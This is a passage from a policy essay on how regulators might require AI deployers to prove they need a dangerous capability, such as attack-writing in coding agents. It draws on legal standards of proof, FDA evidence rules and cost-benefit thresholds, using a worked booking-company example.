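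Strict necessity goes further, because the company must also rule out other ways of doing the work, such as paying a penetration-testing firm to check those repairs. A determined regulator might then ask why the company doesn't redesign its vouchers, or whether a booking service needs vouchers at all. At that point the regulator is close to running the business. That intrusion may be justified for a model that can design dangerous viruses, because one mistake could kill many people. For most other capabilities, the minimum-necessary standard seems better.

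### How sure does the regulator have to be?

In 1975 Frank Addington's mother asked a Texas court to commit him to a mental hospital indefinitely. He conceded that he was mentally ill but denied that he was dangerous, and argued that the state should have to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt, as in a criminal trial. Chief Justice Burger explained in *Addington v. Texas* (1979) that a standard of proof divides the risk of a mistake between the two sides.

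In an ordinary dispute over money, the claimant needs only a *preponderance of the evidence*, meaning that the claim is more likely true than not, so the two sides share the risk of error roughly equally. The Supreme Court thought this unfair to Addington, because wrongly confining a person harms him much more than wrongly releasing him harms the state. But the Court thought proof beyond a reasonable doubt was too much to ask, because psychiatrists can rarely be that certain about who is dangerous. It chose a standard in between, *clear and convincing evidence*, which courts also use in some fraud and deportation cases. Burger admitted that no study had directly tested how jurors understand the three standards, and suspected that they understood the middle one least.

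The same reasoning suggests requiring more than a preponderance of the evidence when a capability is very dangerous. Wrongly refusing the booking company would reduce its productivity somewhat, whereas strangers may suffer an attack if the regulator wrongly approves the capability. Certainty is impossible here too, because judging need partly means predicting next year's work.

The standard of proof also affects how much the burden of proof matters. The company's comparison of 1,000 tasks per agent was inconclusive, but someone with no prior view would infer from it only about a 4% chance that the filtered agent's loss exceeds the 5-point margin. If the standard is "more likely than not", the company therefore loses whichever side has the burden. If the regulator instead requires the whole 95% interval to fall on one side of the margin, neither side can prove its case, so the side with the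 burden loses.

#### The evidence required for a new drug

US drug law specifies the kind of evidence instead of a degree of certainty. A company that wants to sell a new drug must provide "substantial evidence" that it works. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guide for drug companies, explains that this means adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts, with results that allow such experts to conclude "fairly and responsibly" that the drug will do what its label says. A good investigation separates the drug's effect from natural changes in the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation.

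People disagree about how many investigations are enough. Since 1997 the law has let the FDA accept one good trial with confirmatory evidence, and in February 2026 two FDA leaders made this the default for new products. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former senior officials were concerned about how the agency had developed and announced the policy. Public Citizen objects that the two leaders cited no evidence for their prediction that drug development would surge.

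If a rule for AI borrowed this approach, the booking company's first ten voucher repairs would count as the main study and the 30 older ones as confirmation. The unfiltered agent completed 36 of the 40 repairs, and the filtered agent completed none. Comparing a trial's patients with patients outside the trial is prone to bias, but the FDA sometimes accepts such a comparison if the effect is so large that bias probably can't explain all of it. A regulator could likewise accept a simple study from a small company when the gap between the agents is this wide.

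### A rule for weighing need against harm

The FDA calls proof that a drug works "necessary but not sufficient" for approval, because the drug's benefits must also outweigh its risks. It adds that a riskier drug may require a larger and more certain benefit. A simple formula expresses the same idea for AI capabilities.

Suppose a capability brings a benefit *B* if the deployer needs it and no benefit otherwise, while outsiders face an expected harm *R* in both cases. If *p* is the probability that the deployer needs it, approval produces an average gain of *pB* − *R*, and refusal produces nothing. The regulator should therefore approve when:

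*p* > *R* ÷ *B*

| Benefit if needed (*B*) | Expected harm (*R*) | Probability of need required |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | More than 20% |
| 10 | 9 | More than 90% |
| 10 | 12 | No probability is high enough |

In the last row, the regulator should refuse even a deployer that certainly needs the capability. A penetration-testing firm can prove that its work requires attack-writing, but if its agent is likely to do more harm than the work is worth, the regulator should not approve the agent until the firm makes it safer. A need study can only raise *p*, so the firm would have to use a safety case to support a lower value of *R*.

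The formula also implies that no single standard of proof suits every capability, because a preponderance is right only when the harm is exactly half the benefit. In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2011) argues similarly that the law's familiar standards have little to do with what would make society better off. Kaplow also argues that the best standard for licences and other decisions about future conduct can be much higher or much lower than a preponderance.

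#### The booking company's numbers

In an earlier example, the ability to write attacks added $10,000 a year in benefit and $45,000 in expected harm. That makes *R* ÷ *B* 4.5, so no evidence of need could justify using the unfiltered agent for everything.

Now suppose the company uses it only for voucher repairs, which make up 1% of its tasks. If the harm falls in proportion to use, *R* drops to $450. Voucher repairs accounted for 0.9 points of the 2-point gap between the agents, so suppose they also provide 45% of the benefit, or $4,500. The required probability is then 10%, which the company's evidence easily exceeds. Narrowing the request helped the company more than any extra proof could have.

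However, the harm may not fall that far, because an engineer or intruder needs only one session to write an attack and take it elsewhere. If restricting the agent reduced *R* only to $5,000, the regulator should still refuse.

#### Why medicine uses a different formula

Doctors use a related rule to decide whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), by Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, derives a probability of disease below which a doctor should withhold treatment. In its usual form, the threshold is *R* ÷ (*R* + *B*), where *R* is the harm of treating someone who is healthy and *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who is ill.

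With a benefit of 10 and a harm of 12, this formula gives a threshold of 55%, so the doctor may still treat. *B* is already net of side effects in patients who are ill, so the formula counts *R* only against healthy patients. But a coding agent that can write attacks endangers outsiders even if its owner needs it. A regulator that copied the medical formula without adjusting *B* for this harm would approve capabilities that do more harm than good. *The threshold model revisited* warns that doctors have made similar mistakes, because the right threshold depends on how they define the disease, the benefits and the harms.

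#### What a favourable study is worth

A study does not directly give the regulator *p*. Suppose 90% of companies that need a capability would get a favourable result, but 20% of those that don't need it would also get one, through chance or bias. How strongly a favourable result indicates need then depends on what share of applicants need the capability.

| Applicants who need the capability | Favourable results that are correct |
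|---|---|
| 10% (ordinary software companies, for example) | 33% |
| 50% (security firms, for example) | 82% |

If the harm is half the benefit, the regulator should approve the security firm and refuse the ordinary company, even though their studies look identical. The ordinary company could fairly complain that it was refused because other applicants' claims are weak. It can respond by submitting a better study, such as one run by an independent tester.

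#### Nobody knows *R*

The rule's main weakness is that estimates of harm are poor. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) contrast AI with aviation, where American regulators can require that failures preventing safe flight and landing happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. They consider estimates of AI risk still too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision. A fixed limit on risk also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, so someone other than the deployer should estimate *R*.

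*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) shows how someone else might estimate the risk. It builds nine models of cyberattacks, divides each attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. It then combines these estimates by repeatedly drawing random values from them, which gives a range of possible outcomes instead of a single figure.

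That range can be very wide. If *R* is the product of four numbers and each could be half or double the best guess, the true harm could be from one-sixteenth to sixteen times the estimate. If the benefit is 10 and the best guess for the harm is 2, the required probability of need could be as low as about 1%, or, at the other extreme, the capability could be unacceptable at any probability. All four errors will rarely be in the same direction, but even two could change the decision.

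The formula also treats a dollar of harm to a stranger as cancelling a dollar of benefit to the company, which many people would reject. And it assumes that refusal prevents the harm. *Burden of Proof* similarly assumes that the authorities can enforce a prohibition perfectly and at no cost, but acknowledges that this is often unrealistic. If a company that is refused an unfiltered agent can download an open-weight model with the same ability, *R* should include only the harm that refusal would prevent.

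Koessler and colleagues would let risk limits inform decisions but not determine them, and would rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are easier to measure. Applied to proof of need, that would mean using the formula to sort capabilities into broad groups. If the plausible harm is tiny compared with the benefit, the regulator needn't ask for proof. If the harm clearly exceeds the benefit, proof of need should not change the decision. In between, the regulator should ask for firmer evidence as the likely harm grows.

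### The case for placing the burden on deployers

Deployers hold the records of their own work, so if challengers had the burden of proof, a deployer could win by keeping poor records. *Acting with AI* (2026), a proposal for deciding who pays when AI agents cause harm, addresses a similar problem by letting a court draw conclusions against whoever controlled the logging, or shift the burden of proof to them, if logs are missing or self-serving.

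Another argument is that it is better to ask for proof of need before the system is running. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) notes that other safety-critical technologies need approval for use, and proposes that authorities require approval for each high-risk use of AI. The proposal would score a system on risk, alignment, externality, control and auditability, but not on need. A regulator that already reviewed individual deployments could add it. Regulators often have far less money than the companies they oversee. Malgieri and Pasquale, who would make AI developers justify high-risk systems in advance, suggest that licence fees could help pay for them.

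The strongest argument against the burden is its cost. The study of 700 shared tasks estimated earlier would cost about $24,000, more than two years of the booking company's $10,000 annual benefit from the capability. A company a hundred times larger might pay the same $24,000 to protect a benefit of $1 million a year. *Burden of Proof* points out that when applying for permission is expensive, only those with enough to gain will apply. The burden would therefore keep small companies with a real need from applying, but not large ones with a doubtful need, which would hire consultants.

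Delay also does harm. If approval takes six months, customers can keep spending the same voucher twice in the meantime. Anderljung and Hazell add that restrictions can harm people other than the user, for example if academics lose access to the strongest models and can no longer examine their flaws.

The cost of proving need depends heavily on how many types of task the company wants the capability for. At the same prices, testing both agents on 40 voucher repairs would cost $1,360 (40 × $34), so a company that wants the capability only for that type of task can prove its case cheaply. Proving need for every type of task requires a large study, which gives companies a useful reason to ask for less.

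### Which objections to employer validation carry over?

The Office of Legal Counsel made several practical objections to the 1978 Guidelines in its June 2026 opinion, and most of them would apply to AI.

A deployer, like an employer, could pay once for a study and again to defend it. A regulator could reduce the second expense by approving the study's design in advance and agreeing not to revisit the design later.

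The Office of Legal Counsel cites a law review article that calls the rules for validating employment tests "incomprehensible" to the typical employer, and mentions a popular 192-page guide to them. A need study would be no easier for a booking company, because it involves margins, intervals and sampling. Shared studies and standard task sets would help, but someone would still have to understand the statistics.

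One objection to requiring validation is that employers may stop trying new ways of hiring if they have to validate each one. This objection may be even stronger for AI, because companies often discover what a model is good for by using it. The booking company named voucher repairs in advance only because its engineers already understood the problem. A short trial period, with the agent in a test copy of the software and no connection to outside networks, would let companies explore before they have to prove need.

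The opinion's central objection, that employers come under pressure to hire by race, does not apply to AI deployers. A deployer that cannot afford a need study can use the filtered agent, and nobody suffers discrimination as a result. The rule is meant to have this effect on companies that never needed the capability. Companies that did need it lose something, but that loss is part of the cost objection.

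The Office of Legal Counsel complained that almost no hiring practice escapes the duty to validate. The same complaint would apply to an AI rule that covered every capability that might conceivably cause harm. The office also noted that nobody can justify a practice until the challenger has identified it. To keep the rule from reaching that far, a regulator should likewise have to name the capability that worries it, instead of asking a deployer to justify "advanced AI".

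### Developer or deployer?

According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the EU AI Act addresses misuse at the deployment stage only indirectly, mainly by requiring deployers of high-risk systems to follow the supplier's instructions. It does not require them to anticipate that someone might repurpose or hijack an agent.

Developers are better placed to compare the two versions of an agent, but they cannot tell how important a working attack is to a particular company. Anderljung and Hazell observe that whether an answer is harmful depends largely on context, which the model's creator often lacks.

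If deployers alone had to prove need, developers would have a reason not to offer restricted agents. A company can easily show that it needs an unrestricted agent when nobody sells a restricted one, and the developer may prefer to sell the unrestricted one. Putting the whole burden on developers would require them to predict every customer's work, and they would probably just claim in general terms that security professionals need agents that can write attack code.

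*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) favours rules that follow an action from provider to deployer to overseer and give each "the share of responsibility it can bear". A rule on need could require the developer to publish how the filtered and unfiltered versions perform on common types of task, or explain why it cannot offer a filtered version. The deployer would then have to convince the regulator that its own tasks require the capability. If the developer's figures were missing or misleading, the developer should lose the right to sell the unfiltered version, since the deployer could not have produced them itself.

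This division would not work for open-weight models whose developers have disappeared or are beyond the regulator's reach. The deployer would then have to find its own alternative and pay for the whole comparison.

### Every capability, or only the most dangerous?

Malgieri and Pasquale would start with the largest companies but gradually extend their licensing scheme to other uses of AI. A company could not escape such a broad duty by describing its system as low-risk. The duty would also cover small risks that add up. If 10,000 companies each have a capability that causes $500 a year in expected harm, the total is $5 million a year.

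Anderljung and Hazell favour a narrower approach. They point out that the law usually punishes people after they cause harm, but makes exceptions for things like chemical weapons.

The cost of proof favours the narrower duty. When a regulator refuses a capability to a company that doesn't need it, it prevents the expected harm. If that harm is $45,000 a year, $24,000 studies pay for themselves within a year if just over half lead to a justified refusal. If the harm is $500 a year, they would take 48 years to pay for themselves even if every refusal were justified. Developers could handle such small risks more cheaply by making the filtered version the default.

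A narrow duty needs a clear trigger, and the capability thresholds that developers already use are the obvious candidate. Koessler and colleagues identify two problems with them. Developers have mostly considered whether a capability could cause great harm and not how likely that harm is, which can make a threshold too strict. Thresholds for different capabilities may also correspond to very different levels of risk, so one company might have to prove that it needs a fairly safe capability while another gets a more dangerous one without having to prove need. A regulator could use rough estimates of *R*, even if they are too imprecise to decide individual cases, to check that the capabilities on its list are more dangerous than the ones it left off.
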